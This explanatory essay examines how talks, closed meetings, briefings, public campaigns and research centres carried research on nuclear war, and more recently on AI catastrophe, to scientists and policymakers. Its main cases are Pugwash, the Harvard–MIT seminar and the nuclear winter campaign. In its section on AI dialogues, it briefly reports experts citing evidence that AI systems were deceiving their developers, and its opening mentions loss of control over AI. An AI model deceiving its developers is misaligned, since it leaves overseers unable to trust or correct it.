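# How Talks, Seminars and Research Centres Carry Research on Nuclear and AI Catastrophe to Scientists and Policymakers

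## The channels, their audiences and what counts as influence

Scientists have warned colleagues and governments about nuclear war since 1945, and researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have more recently begun to warn them about losing control of it. Much of this happens in ordinary settings, such as a physicist's talk in another university's department, a private three-day meeting of experts, or a half-hour meeting between two researchers and a senator's staff. Universities also run centres where people work on these dangers full time. The settings differ considerably in who attends and what those people can do afterwards, so evidence that a talk worked in one may be a poor guide to the others.

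Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event, such as nuclear war or loss of control over advanced AI, that would kill or disempower a large part of humanity. U.S. law similarly defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events consequential "enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and keeps the term existential risk for outcomes that would end in human extinction. A nuclear war that left survivors could therefore be catastrophic without being existential. The statute lists nuclear war among its examples of threats but doesn't mention AI by name, though AI fits under a broader phrase about intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies. Congress wrote these definitions in 2022, when it also told the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of such risks and to report on them every ten years. Willis, Narayanan and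 colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, wrote the first assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*.

### Seven channels

Apart from the seminar's, the durations below are rough norms and not measurements.

| Channel | Who is in the room | Who chose them | Length of contact | What they can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departmental seminar | Researchers and graduate students in one field | Themselves, partly out of duty | Often 90 minutes | Check the argument, cite it, take up the problem |
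| Colloquium | A whole university department, including people outside the speaker's specialty | Themselves, largely out of habit | About an hour | Redirect some research, teach the subject, lend their names |
| Conference session | Specialists from many institutions | Themselves, from a programme of competing sessions | 15 to 30 minutes a talk | Carry the work back to their own departments |
| Public lecture | Anyone who hears of it | Themselves, for the topic or the speaker | An hour or so, once | Vote, donate, sign, write to a representative |
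| Closed expert meeting | Scientists and former officials, sometimes serving ones | The organisers, by invitation | A day to a week, sometimes again every year | Advise their governments, draft proposals together |
| Briefing | A lawmaker, an official or their staff | The experts who ask for the meeting, or the office that invites them | Under an hour | Put a question at a hearing, draft text, ask for more |
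| Research centre | Staff, students, visiting fellows | The centre, through hiring and admissions | Months to years | Make a career of the subject, host all the other channels |

Good measurements exist only for seminars, and they come from economics. Dupas, Modestino and colleagues (2022), in *Gender and the Dynamics of Economics Seminars*, had volunteers log every exchange between speaker and audience in 460 talks at 32 universities in early 2019. Excluding talks by job candidates, seminars drew 28 people on average and most often ran for 90 minutes. The first question came after about seven minutes. Audiences asked about 26 questions, which took up about 24 minutes including the answers. Roughly 35% of the questions asked for clarification, and a tenth or less were criticisms. Economists have a reputation for interrupting, so seminars in physics or computer science may well be quieter.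 Dupas, Handlan and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Differences in Economics Seminars*, used data on thousands of talks and found that audiences interrupt women more than men within the same seminar series.

A colloquium reaches people a seminar misses. Physics departments commonly hold one every week, and a fair part of the audience attends whatever the topic. This helps a speaker on nuclear war reach people who would never have sought out a talk on it. They can rarely check the speaker's specialist claims on the spot, but they have technical skills and students of their own. Listeners at a conference session, by contrast, know the field and have picked the talk from a crowded programme, but Dupas and colleagues describe conference talks as more structured and typically less interactive than university seminars.

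Closed expert meetings and briefings reach fewer people but offer more direct access to policymakers. In a closed meeting, the organisers decide who comes, and participants usually agree not to attribute remarks, which lets people with official ties think aloud. Despite its name, the Harvard–MIT arms control seminar of the early 1960s was closer to this kind of meeting than to a departmental seminar. A briefing is shorter and more one-sided. Experts inform a lawmaker, an official or their staff, and sometimes end with a request. The listener may have many other subjects to deal with that week.

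A research centre is a lasting university unit with its own staff and funds. It does research and also hosts visitors, meetings and policy work. Unlike a visiting speaker, it can wait years for an official to take an interest.

### From reach to decision

A talk can influence catastrophic risk in four steps: it reaches people, some of them change their beliefs, some of those change their behaviour, and eventually somebody with authority changes a decision. The social psychologist William McGuire, whose work The Communication Initiative summarises, divided persuasion into twelve steps, beginning with exposure to a message and attention to it. Four are enough here because each needs a different kind of evidence: a headcount, a survey of opinions, a record of what people did, and a trail of official documents. The steps end at decisions because nobody can observe a war that did not happen. Their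 order can vary, and some can be skipped. For example, a legislative aide who already agrees with the speaker may need only a draft amendment to act.

An invented example shows how the numbers shrink. A colloquium on accidental nuclear war draws 120 people. Thirty of them leave with a different view of how likely a false alarm is to end in a launch. Six of the thirty do something about it in the following year: one moves part of a research programme, five volunteer to brief legislators. Each of the six has one chance in sixty of tipping some government decision. The expected yield is

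120 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 1/60 = 0.1

so it would take ten such colloquia, on average, to change one decision. The proportion who act, six in 120 or 5%, is the conversion rate. An equally invented briefing for four staff members could do as well. If one of the four changes their mind, has an even chance of acting on it, and then has one chance in five of altering the outcome, the product is again 0.1. Because the steps multiply, doubling the audience doubles the yield only if the newcomers are as open to persuasion, and as well placed, as the people who were coming anyway.

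Real figures for a whole chain are rare, and those that exist look much more favourable. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) reported a 1998 survey that asked Canadian social scientists how their research from the previous five years had been used. Of the 1,229 who gave usable answers, 868 had passed results on to practitioners and professionals. About 800 believed that the recipients had read and understood the work, 630 had seen it cited in practitioners' reports, and 534 knew of efforts to adopt it. Some 460 thought they had influenced a decision, and 412 reported a practical application.

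The finding that a third of the sample reached the top rung is hard to take at face value, because an answer of "sometimes" counted as success, each figure covers five years of work rather than a single talk, and nobody asked the practitioners. The figures for the bottom of the ladder are more believable, since researchers know whether they sent their results to anyone. The largest loss also occurred there, as 361 people, or 29%, had passed nothing on.

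Landry and colleagues then looked at what distinguished the researchers who got further. Personal contacts, committee work and sending reports to outside organisations were associated with passing results on and, more weakly, with getting them read, but made no detectable difference after that. At nearly every step, it mattered how receptive users seemed, meaning whether they found the research pertinent, credible and timely. A 10% rise on an index of this receptiveness was associated with a 5.5% rise in the likelihood of passing results on, compared with 1.3% for an equal rise in dissemination effort. Some of this may be hindsight, as researchers whose work was used will tend to remember the users as receptive. But the results suggest that a speaker's effort matters less than the audience's receptiveness.

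Officials can use research instrumentally, to reach a decision they would not otherwise have made; conceptually, taking new ideas from it without changing their decisions; or symbolically, to justify a view they already held. A minister who quotes a study of nuclear war in a speech might be doing any of these.

### Epistemic communities

The audience's state of mind is also central to the best-known theory of how experts influence governments. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, called the experts in question an epistemic community. By this Haas meant a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. They may come from several disciplines, but they share four things:

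- values, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which policies would affect it;
- tests of validity, that is, common standards for deciding which claims to accept;
- policy aims, to which they direct their professional skills.

American arms controllers of the 1960s are the standard nuclear case. Very roughly, they cared more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning one, and they believed that missile defences would push the other side to build more missiles. They trusted technical and strategic analysis to settle disputes, and they wanted negotiated limits. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that their ideas spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the 1972 treaty restricting antiballistic missiles. Adler also found that this community was a collection of factions with common rivals, so a community can evidently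 share the four features only loosely.

The definition excludes many groups that also talk to governments. Members of a profession may share causal approaches and a body of knowledge, but they lack the common values the definition requires. A physics department listening to a colloquium is therefore not an epistemic community, though some of its members may join one. According to Haas, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if the evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. This test is demanding, and it's unclear how many expert networks would pass it. Members don't have to meet regularly. Their ideas travel through conferences, journals, joint research and informal contacts, and the seven channels provide some of these routes.

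Haas expected such communities to matter most when governments are uncertain. Leaders ordinarily know roughly who their allies are and what they want, and their ministries have procedures for getting it. After a crisis, a failed policy or an alarming scientific finding, leaders may be unable to tell which course serves even their own political interests, and the procedures may break down. They then look for people who can explain what causes what, and the explanation can shape what a government takes its interests to be. Haas had in mind uncertainty that expertise can reduce, about physical and social processes such as damage to the ozone layer, rather than about a rival's intentions. Influence should be greater still where a government is regulating something for the first time and has no settled views, which is now truer of AI than of nuclear weapons.

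None of this guarantees that governments follow the advice. Haas grants that leaders may consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, to put off a decision, or to have someone to share the blame with. Earlier studies had found that scientists had only slight and passing influence on American policy. When experts split into factions, politics tended to settle the matter. The theory is also about influence rather than truth, so a persuasive community can still be wrong.

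### Counterfactuals and self-selection

Experts can be present when a policy changes without having caused the change. The effect of a talk, briefing or centre is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. Suppose that three of the six people who acted after the invented colloquium had already planned to do so. The yield then falls by half, and it takes twenty colloquia to change one decision, although every figure the organisers could have recorded stays the same.

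Researchers cannot observe the counterfactual directly, so they need a proxy for it. Haas recommends comparing countries where an epistemic community was active with countries where it was not, and comparing policy before, during and after its period of activity. But under Haas's own theory, the comparison over time can mislead. If governments turn to experts after a shock, the shock and the advice arrive together, and researchers who simply compare policy before and after will credit the experts with changes the crisis would have caused anyway.

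Self-selection is the distortion that arises when people choose whether to attend an event or answer a survey. Kennedy, Jensen and Verbeke (2017), in *Preaching to the scientifically converted*, measured it at three British science festivals in 2013 and 2014 by questioning visitors before their visit. Between 71% and 80% held a degree, against a national figure that the paper gives as 27% in one place and 38% in another. At two of the festivals, 88% and 92% of visitors were already interested in science. An organiser who surveyed visitors only at the exit might have credited the festival with this interest.

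Self-selection also happens within an event. Kennedy and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which festival visitors who had talked with a science professional were 15% to 19% more likely to report that they had learned something. People who approach a scientist at a festival are probably more curious to begin with, which could explain some or all of the difference. Surveys add further self-selection because people choose whether to reply. The Canadian ladder is based on usable answers from 38% of the academics who received the questionnaire, and those with a success to report may have been more willing to fill it in.

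Attendance figures have both problems. They count the people at the first step but don't record what those people believed beforehand, what they did next or whether they would have done it anyway. A talk to 500 supporters may well produce less change than a seminar with 28 doubters.

In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment of university research, British universities submit impact case studies, short documents that set out what their research changed outside academia. Under the guidance for REF 2029 (2025), assessors judge these on "reach" and "significance". Imperial College London's *Engagement and impact*, a guide for its own researchers, explains reach as the extent and diversity of the beneficiaries, and significance as how much outcomes improved for them. By that definition, a packed lecture has no reach unless the university can show that something changed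 for someone outside academia.

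## Choosing between closed meetings and a public announcement

During the Cold War, scientists who feared nuclear war tried private persuasion and, later, a publicity campaign. They worked privately through an arms control seminar in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and through the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists met behind closed doors. Defenders of these meetings credit them with much of the thinking behind the 1972 treaty on missile defence. The publicity campaign began in October 1983, when the astronomer Carl Sagan warned millions of Americans that smoke from burning cities could chill the whole planet. Both efforts reached people in government, but it is much harder to show that either changed a decision.

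### The Harvard–MIT seminar

Around 1960, academics from Harvard and MIT met to work out how two nuclear rivals could limit their weapons without trusting each other. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) names nine participants, six of whom later held government posts.

| Participant | Government role |
|---|---|
| McGeorge Bundy | National security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson |
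| Walt Rostow | Bundy's deputy, and later Bundy's successor |
| Jerome Wiesner | Kennedy's science adviser |
| Abram Chayes | Legal adviser at the State Department under Kennedy |
| Morton Halperin | Pentagon official under Johnson, then on Nixon's National Security Council staff |
| Henry Kissinger | Nixon's national security adviser during the missile treaty talks |
| Milton Katz | None afterwards, but had earlier run the Marshall Plan in Europe |
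| Thomas Schelling | None, but advised the government from outside |
| Paul Doty | None, but advised the White House on science and led private talks with Soviet scientists |

The seminar had very direct access to government and hardly needed to persuade officials, because within a year or so several of its members were officials. The seminar was not necessarily the reason for their appointments. Kennedy recruited heavily from Harvard and MIT, and would probably have hired Bundy and Wiesner even if they had never attended. But the meetings could have given members a shared way of thinking about nuclear weapons, which they then took into different parts of the government.

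The central idea was stability, and it ran against military common sense because it implied that each country is safer when its enemy's retaliatory forces are safe. If both sides have missiles that can survive an attack, neither can disarm the other by striking first, so neither has much reason to hurry in a crisis. But if one side's missiles are vulnerable, its leaders may fear losing them and fire early, which endangers the other side too.

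The same reasoning counts against defending cities. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being hit by a surprise attack. The enemy could see such a defence as preparation to strike first, and would build more missiles to get through it. These theories seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps leave Soviet missiles off its target list and its own cities undefended. Senior American officers mostly found the theories "odd", according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler cites in *The emergence of cooperation*.

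The arms controllers talked in private but published the results for others to debate. The journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to arms control in the autumn of 1960, and by Adler's account an enlarged edition of 20,000 copies sold out and went into a second printing.

### Pugwash and the Soviet connection

The seminar could reach Washington but not Moscow, which the arms controllers reached through the Pugwash conferences. These were named after the Canadian fishing village where 22 scientists from ten countries first met in July 1957. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes their growth to 175 participants at the London conference of 1962. A small committee with British, American and Soviet members chose whom to invite, and invited them as individuals rather than as delegates of their governments. Participants met for three to five days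 and argued in private, sometimes heatedly, then published a statement of findings and recommendations. The organisers also sent proceedings and a newsletter, about 850 copies in all, to participants, heads of state and interested institutions.

Even these closed meetings grew out of a public announcement. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein published a manifesto on the hydrogen bomb that urged scientists to meet, and newspapers around the world covered it. Once the meetings began, the organisers worked hard to look neutral. They broke with their first patron, the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, because Americans had come to see him as pro-Soviet. In the 1960s the host country's science academy usually paid for the conferences, which gave them some prestige and also gave governments a way to influence them.

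Western governments were suspicious of Pugwash at first. Communist countries sent what amounted to official delegations, and some critics regarded the Western participants as unwitting tools of Soviet policy. But these delegations also gave Pugwash a route to the officials who sent them. Kraft and colleagues describe how, over the 1960s and 1970s, both sides came to value Pugwash as a place to try out ideas without committing anyone. In 1967 Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran it, called it "an unofficial channel of communication through which ideas could be ventilated".

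American scientists made the case against missile defence to their Soviet counterparts in closed meetings. At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. Ruina had until recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, so Soviet listeners had reason to think the argument had some standing in Washington. That November, the Soviet army paraded what looked like an interceptor for its own missile defence. From 1965, Doty led a smaller Soviet–American study group, an offshoot of Pugwash, which met for ten years and allowed the same people to keep discussing their disagreement.

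Soviet leaders took years to accept limits on missile defences. At a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for such limits to Premier Alexei Kosygin, who answered that defending one's own people was moral. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each country to two defended sites.

### Did the scientists cause the treaty?

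Adler's argument in *The emergence of cooperation* starts from the fact that nobody has experienced a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers. Leaders must form their expectations from theories and models, so the people who supply the theories shape what leaders consider sensible. On this account, the American government chose the epistemic community's ideas as a basis for negotiation, and Soviet experts adopted them. The scientists made it possible to consider limiting defences, and they could do so without winning every argument with a president, as long as presidents came to argue in their terms.

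Sceptics reply that scientists had little influence over statesmen, who took the advice that suited them, and that power and money explain the treaty well enough. Adler's own notes list several reasons the Soviet leaders had for signing that had nothing to do with Pugwash. They thought the Americans were ahead in technology, wanted formal recognition of parity, and hoped to spend the savings on the civilian economy. Evangelista adds the memory of the Second World War and a genuine fear of another.

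Both accounts predict a treaty, so its signing can't decide between them. The decisions that came before it are more informative, and they favour the sceptics. In January 1967 McNamara brought Johnson's current and former science advisers to the White House, and they advised against trying to defend the country from a Soviet attack. Johnson still approved a missile defence that September, though a light one that the administration presented as protection against China. Nixon then redirected it to guard missile silos. The scientists had ample access, yet two presidents in a row built a system that most of them opposed.

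The 1969 fight in Congress fits neither account well. The scientists took their case to the public and to Senate hearings, and the system barely survived. The strategist Herman Kahn, who favoured missile defence, complained that about 90% of the scientists who normally spoke in public on such matters were against it. Residents of several cities also objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. This open political fight had made the system less attractive to keep by the time Nixon's negotiators traded it away, so the private network was not solely responsible for that outcome.

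Soviet articles in 1964 and 1965 were already discussing a change in military doctrine. The timing is consistent with influence from the Udaipur paper, but also with the Soviet military reassessing its doctrine for its own reasons or reacting late to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Analysts at RAND had noted in the early 1960s that Soviet planners showed no interest in the technical approach to arms control, and another observer saw some change only after the crisis.

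The best evidence that the scientists influenced policy is a draft memorandum on Pugwash's first fifteen years, which Evangelista found in the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, had it among his papers in September 1972. The memorandum told the Academy's leaders that governments had taken up several Pugwash proposals and included them in treaties. It named six agreements, including the treaty on missile defence. Because it wasn't written for Western readers, it is stronger evidence than a public tribute would be. But it is still a report by the head of a programme to the people who paid for it, and crediting one movement with six agreements in nine years probably gives it too much credit.

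Perhaps the sceptics are right about the treaty's timing and Adler is right about its content. Cost and parity gave Soviet leaders a reason to want some agreement with the Americans, but they don't explain why the two countries chose to restrict defences, which Kosygin had called moral, and leave themselves open to attack. Risse-Kappen (1994), in *Ideas do not float freely*, similarly argues that theories based on power alone cannot account for the specific content of the change in Soviet policy at the end of the Cold War. But ideas also need a way into a political system and supporters inside it, and both differ from country to country. According to Evangelista, Soviet scientists had privileged access to the leadership, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups for a hearing. A closed meeting may therefore work better with a centralised government, if somebody at the top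 is willing to listen.

Confidentiality let participants speak freely, but it also makes it hard to find out whether doing so achieved anything. More archival work may not resolve this. Kraft and colleagues point out that many of the relevant papers remain classified and that informal channels are designed to leave few traces.

### How scientists announced nuclear winter

The nuclear winter campaign left a much fuller record. A Swedish journal had asked the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks to write about the ozone layer, and in 1982 they realised that fires after a nuclear war would fill the air with smoke. Five American scientists, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, then calculated how the smoke would affect temperatures. Their study is known as TTAPS, after their initials. In their baseline case, a war of 5,000 megatons, land temperatures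 fell to about minus 20 degrees Celsius within about a month.

Sagan did more to get the nuclear winter research out than to produce the science. Three of his co-authors worked at a NASA research centre whose director feared antagonising the Reagan administration. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* recounts how Sagan got the director to drop the objections. As a famous co-author outside the government, Sagan gave the others some protection.

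The campaign started with a closed meeting in April 1983, when about a hundred scientists spent several days in Cambridge, Massachusetts, going through the calculations and then the biological consequences. Sagan also sought out likely opponents. In a note to a *Foreign Affairs* article on the policy implications, Sagan (1983) thanks many people for discussions or for reading a draft, including Edward Teller, the leading scientific advocate of new nuclear weapons, and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser.

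The public phase began on Sunday 30 October, when Sagan's article appeared in *Parade*, a newspaper supplement that went to more than 10 million Americans. A two-day conference opened in Washington the next day, Halloween. Fellman, in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*, quotes Sagan telling the scientists and reporters there that this was unfortunately no ghost story "invented to frighten children for a day". Nader, in *‘The Dark Nuclear Winter’*, describes a nearly full hotel room with a great many television cameras, though many of the audience did not return for the second day. That day, a satellite link connected the hall with scientists in Moscow, who broadly agreed with the Americans' findings.

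The paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December, 54 days after the *Parade* article. Its authors had submitted it and other scientists had reviewed it. Until it was published, though, a sceptical meteorologist who hadn't been invited to Cambridge could read the conclusions in a Sunday supplement but could not readily check the calculations.

Critics used this against the organisers. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) complained that a paid publicity campaign had preceded the study, an arrangement more in keeping with "stock-market manipulation or disguised political purposes". The complaint is unfair to the April review, which was more demanding than the review most papers get. But the organisers could have waited eight weeks and avoided giving their opponents an argument about procedure that required no knowledge of smoke.

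In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan had also proposed cutting the world's arsenals below the level at which a war could cause nuclear winter, somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* put the American and Soviet total at 17,000. The proposal gave opponents of the cuts a motive to doubt the climate model, and it let doubters claim that the model had been made to justify the cuts.

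### What scientists made of it

Teller called the projections "premature", and colleagues at the Livermore weapons laboratory told *Time* that they might be two or three times too severe. The more telling criticisms were that the model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, with no coasts and no oceans to hold heat, and that it spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere from the first day. The TTAPS paper had acknowledged much of this and said that oceans would soften the cooling. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued, again in *Foreign Affairs*, that three-dimensional models showed the most apocalyptic outcomes to be very unlikely, though they still predicted a substantial chill.

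Sagan also faced a personal backlash. His fame had won the public over to the idea, so opponents could attack the idea by attacking him, and many scientists disliked seeing a colleague argue a case on television. It's hard to see how a closed meeting could have caused this backlash, which fell on him alone.

Publicity also brought in people and money to check the claim. In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) count eleven comprehensive studies in the eight years after the TTAPS paper, by more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany and Australia. The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency funded some of the work. Many of the later studies found milder effects than TTAPS had, though most still found significant global effects. Publication is meant to allow this kind of correction. The arms controllers' claim that missile defences cause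 arms races has never had a comparable test.

### What Congress and the Pentagon did

The findings quickly drew attention in Washington. On 8 December 1983, before the *Science* paper was published, American and Soviet scientists discussed them at a Senate forum. The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington weighs nuclear winter* reported that Senator William Proxmire held hearings in July 1984 and accused the government of having "mostly ignored" the subject. That September, Sagan and Teller testified alongside Soviet climate scientists at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Climatic, biological, and strategic effects of nuclear war* (1984).

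Congress then issued a more specific instruction than most talks lead to. The defence authorisation act for 1985 required the secretary of defense to review the science, evaluate what it meant for nuclear strategy, arms control and civil defence, and explain how the results would enter policy. The deadline was 1 March 1985, sixteen months after the *Parade* article.

The Pentagon's answer shows how little an instruction can achieve. Weinberger (1985), in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, accepted that a major nuclear war could cool at least the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, but said that nobody could yet predict by how much. The review of the model was competent and cited new work on 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, where the estimated smoke from wildfires was lower than the comparable TTAPS figure by a factor of over 30 in July and almost 300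 in January. Weinberger found that the basics of policy "remain sound". He argued that nuclear winter was another reason to deter war, and that deterrence needed the weapons the administration already wanted. He also saw nuclear winter as a reason for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles.

Two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on the report within days. At the hearing, Sagan complained that the Pentagon had used it to justify existing policy. He said it would earn "a 'D,' or maybe a 'C minus'" as a graduate seminar paper, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*. Congress had the Pentagon redo the report the following year. Meanwhile, the government's auditors concluded in GAO's *Nuclear Winter* that the theory was plausible and that many uncertainties remained.

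Documents released since then show that officials were taking the science more seriously in private than their public statements suggested. In February 1984, two months after the *Science* paper, the Defense Nuclear Agency warned of "atmospheric trauma" in a briefing it prepared (National Security Archive, 2022). A National Security Archive summary also mentions a 1983 study at Livermore, Teller's own laboratory, which found that a nuclear exchange could dramatically change the temperature of the atmosphere. In 1985, a consulting firm told the Pentagon that its plans to evacuate cities would not necessarily improve people's long-term chances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. The research had reached officials and changed what some of them believed, but on the whole it did not change policy.

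### Did it matter in Moscow?

Soviet scientists had joined the research early. Vladimir Alexandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran their own climate model, and the Federation of American Scientists (1984) described their paper as one of the first technical products of a new committee of Soviet scientists interested in arms control. The Soviet government publicly accepted the theory and concluded that the United States should agree to Soviet arms control proposals. Leon Goure, a specialist on Soviet civil defence, told Congress in 1984 that there was no public sign that the theory had affected Soviet strategy or civil defence planning. Weinberger suspected that the Soviets were merely repeating American analysis for propaganda.

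In The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, a declassified assessment from December 1984, American intelligence analysts admitted that they didn't know what Soviet leaders privately thought either. They had debriefed a Soviet scientist who had recently defected, and felt they understood the research fairly well.

Mikhail Gorbachev, the leader who mattered most, gave testimony to the contrary. He told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation, Smithsonian magazine reports, and in an interview in 2000 he again named nuclear winter as a stimulus to act. His own account of his motives deserves some weight. But by 1988 he had good reason to flatter an American scientist who had opposed Reagan's missile defence, and people recalling events after the Cold War had ended well tend to simplify them.

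Historians disagree about nuclear winter's influence. Many have treated it mainly as a political campaign, while others argue that it influenced the American debate and resonated in the Soviet Union too. Scouras and colleagues found "no definitive evidence" that it had a significant impact on the arms reductions of the late 1980s, but they did find plenty of symbolic use. Sagan used it to argue for deep cuts, the Soviet government to argue that even the limited nuclear war of American planning would be devastating, and Reagan to argue for missile defence. Each used it to support an existing policy position, so its appearance in speeches is poor evidence of influence.

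### Where the science stands

Research nearly stopped after the Cold War and resumed in 2007, mostly about a war between India and Pakistan. The first new study estimated that such a war would cool the globe by about 1.25 degrees Celsius for years and cut rainfall and snowfall by 10%. The same researchers found that a large war between the United States and Russia would cool it by seven to eight degrees, and a 2019 repeat with a different climate model gave a similar result.

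The main dispute is about fire. In 2018 a group at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory used the same India–Pakistan scenario and climate model as an earlier study, but simulated the fires in detail and found no nuclear winter in any run. The earlier researchers replied that the simulated fire was unlike those a dense South Asian city would produce. The climate effect depends on how much fuel there is to burn and whether the fires merge into a firestorm, which can lift soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. A Livermore study in 2020 found a larger climate effect than Los Alamos had, but a shorter one than the earlier group had.

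Scouras and colleagues conclude that the science remains unresolved and that nuclear winter is still potentially the worst consequence of a nuclear war. Governments have begun to study it again. Congress ordered a study from the National Academies, which published it in 2025, and the United Nations General Assembly has set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war that is due to report in 2027. Over four decades of checking, Sagan's central claim that a large war could gravely damage the climate far from any target has held up better than the first temperature estimates.

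### Closed dialogues and public declarations on AI

AI researchers have borrowed from both traditions. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings between Chinese and Western experts that began in England in October 2023, most closely resemble Pugwash. The participants talk for a few days and then publish a joint statement. The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025 and included Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The signatories pointed to evidence that AI systems were already deceiving their developers. They called on governments to require safety assurances from developers before deployment and to agree on red lines, with compliance that other countries could verify.

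A day after the Shanghai group finished, China's premier, Li Qiang, opened a large AI conference in the same city by proposing a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Officials must have prepared the proposal well before the scientists signed anything, and outsiders can't tell whether the three earlier dialogues influenced it. The arms controllers had to wait decades to get even partial answers to such questions from archives.

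Assemblies of laureates try to reach a wider audience. In July 2025, eighty years after the first nuclear test, Nobel laureates and nuclear specialists met at the University of Chicago and issued a declaration on preventing nuclear war. They asked governments to keep to the moratorium on nuclear explosions, and asked Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range weapons. They also called for human control over nuclear command as AI spreads. But in October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing, and New START expired in February 2026 with no successor in force.

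In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, publicly called for an international agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the appeal at the United Nations. Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Kratsios was stating the administration's general position rather than replying to the appeal, but his statement made US support for such an agreement look very unlikely.

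Pugwash's treaty took fifteen years, so it is too early to judge these AI efforts by that standard. They also lack the Harvard–MIT group's direct path into government. Bundy and Wiesner went from the seminar to the White House within about a year. The scientists at the AI dialogues have prestige, and ministers listen to some of them, but few seem likely to run a national security staff, and companies as well as governments hold much of the relevant power.

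### Candour and access against reach and scrutiny

The main reason to hold a closed meeting is that people can speak more candidly. A Soviet physicist could hear an argument against missile defence in 1964, doubt it, and discuss it again with the same Americans a year later, without defending a public position in between. Kosygin publicly maintained that missile defence was moral, and a campaign to shame the Soviet government over that position would probably have hardened it. Where governments distrust each other and scientists need official permission to travel, a closed meeting may be the only way to talk. Organisers can also choose participants who have access to those in power.

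Choosing the guests is also a weakness, because organisers can fill a room with people who already agree, and nobody outside will know what the group overlooked. Private advice is also easy to ignore. Johnson heard the science advisers and approved a missile defence anyway, without immediate political consequences. The scientists became harder to ignore when they took the same argument to the Senate.

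A public announcement makes it harder for officials to stay silent. Nuclear winter went from a Sunday supplement to a report by Secretary of Defense Weinberger in sixteen months, and the attention brought funding for research that corrected the original estimates. The chance of correction is a strong reason to announce a new empirical claim publicly, since a closed group may carry its mistakes into government. Publicity is less effective at getting officials to change course. Weinberger had to answer Congress, and he publicly defended existing policy, which must have made it harder to revise later.

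Scientists can control the order of events. The nuclear winter group was right to show its work first to a hundred colleagues in private and to opponents such as Teller, but wrong to tell the public before publishing the evidence. Publishing the paper on the day of the announcement would have had very little downside. Keeping Sagan's proposed warhead limits for a separate occasion might also have helped, although that is understandably a lot to ask of a scientist who believes civilisation is at stake.

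## Speaking to scientists in their own departments and conferences

Scientists without the White House access that McGeorge Bundy and Jerome Wiesner had can try to promote their ideas about arms control by recruiting other scientists first. The usual way to reach them is to give a talk in their department. The Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction has sent speakers to physics departments in the United States since 2020 and asked listeners to join. Unlike most organisers, it has published counts of its talks, audiences and members, so it's possible to estimate roughly how many people a colloquium recruits.

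### A colloquium followed by a sign-up meeting

The coalition grew out of an April 2018 article in the magazine *Physics Today*, in which the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel and two colleagues urged physicists to start educating Congress about nuclear weapons again. There was "very little response", von Hippel recalls in Radio Free's *physicists form a coalition to rein in the nuclear threat* (2023). But another Princeton physicist, Stewart Prager, came to ask why they didn't do something about it themselves. With Zia Mian, who co-directed Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they applied for money from the American Physical Society (APS), a professional body with 55,000 members. The society's Innovation Fund paid for the first two years. The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, also contributed, and the Princeton programme hosted the project.

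The APS supplied staff as well as money. It hired an organiser whose first task was to schedule the colloquia, and its government affairs office helped draw up lists of states and congressional districts to target, according to Johnson, the society's press secretary. About a dozen experts on nuclear arms gave the talks, speaking by video to 60 universities between September 2020 and March 2021. *Once More Into the Breach* (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021) reports that most of these universities were in the districts or states of lawmakers on the armed services committees, which oversee nuclear weapons budgets.

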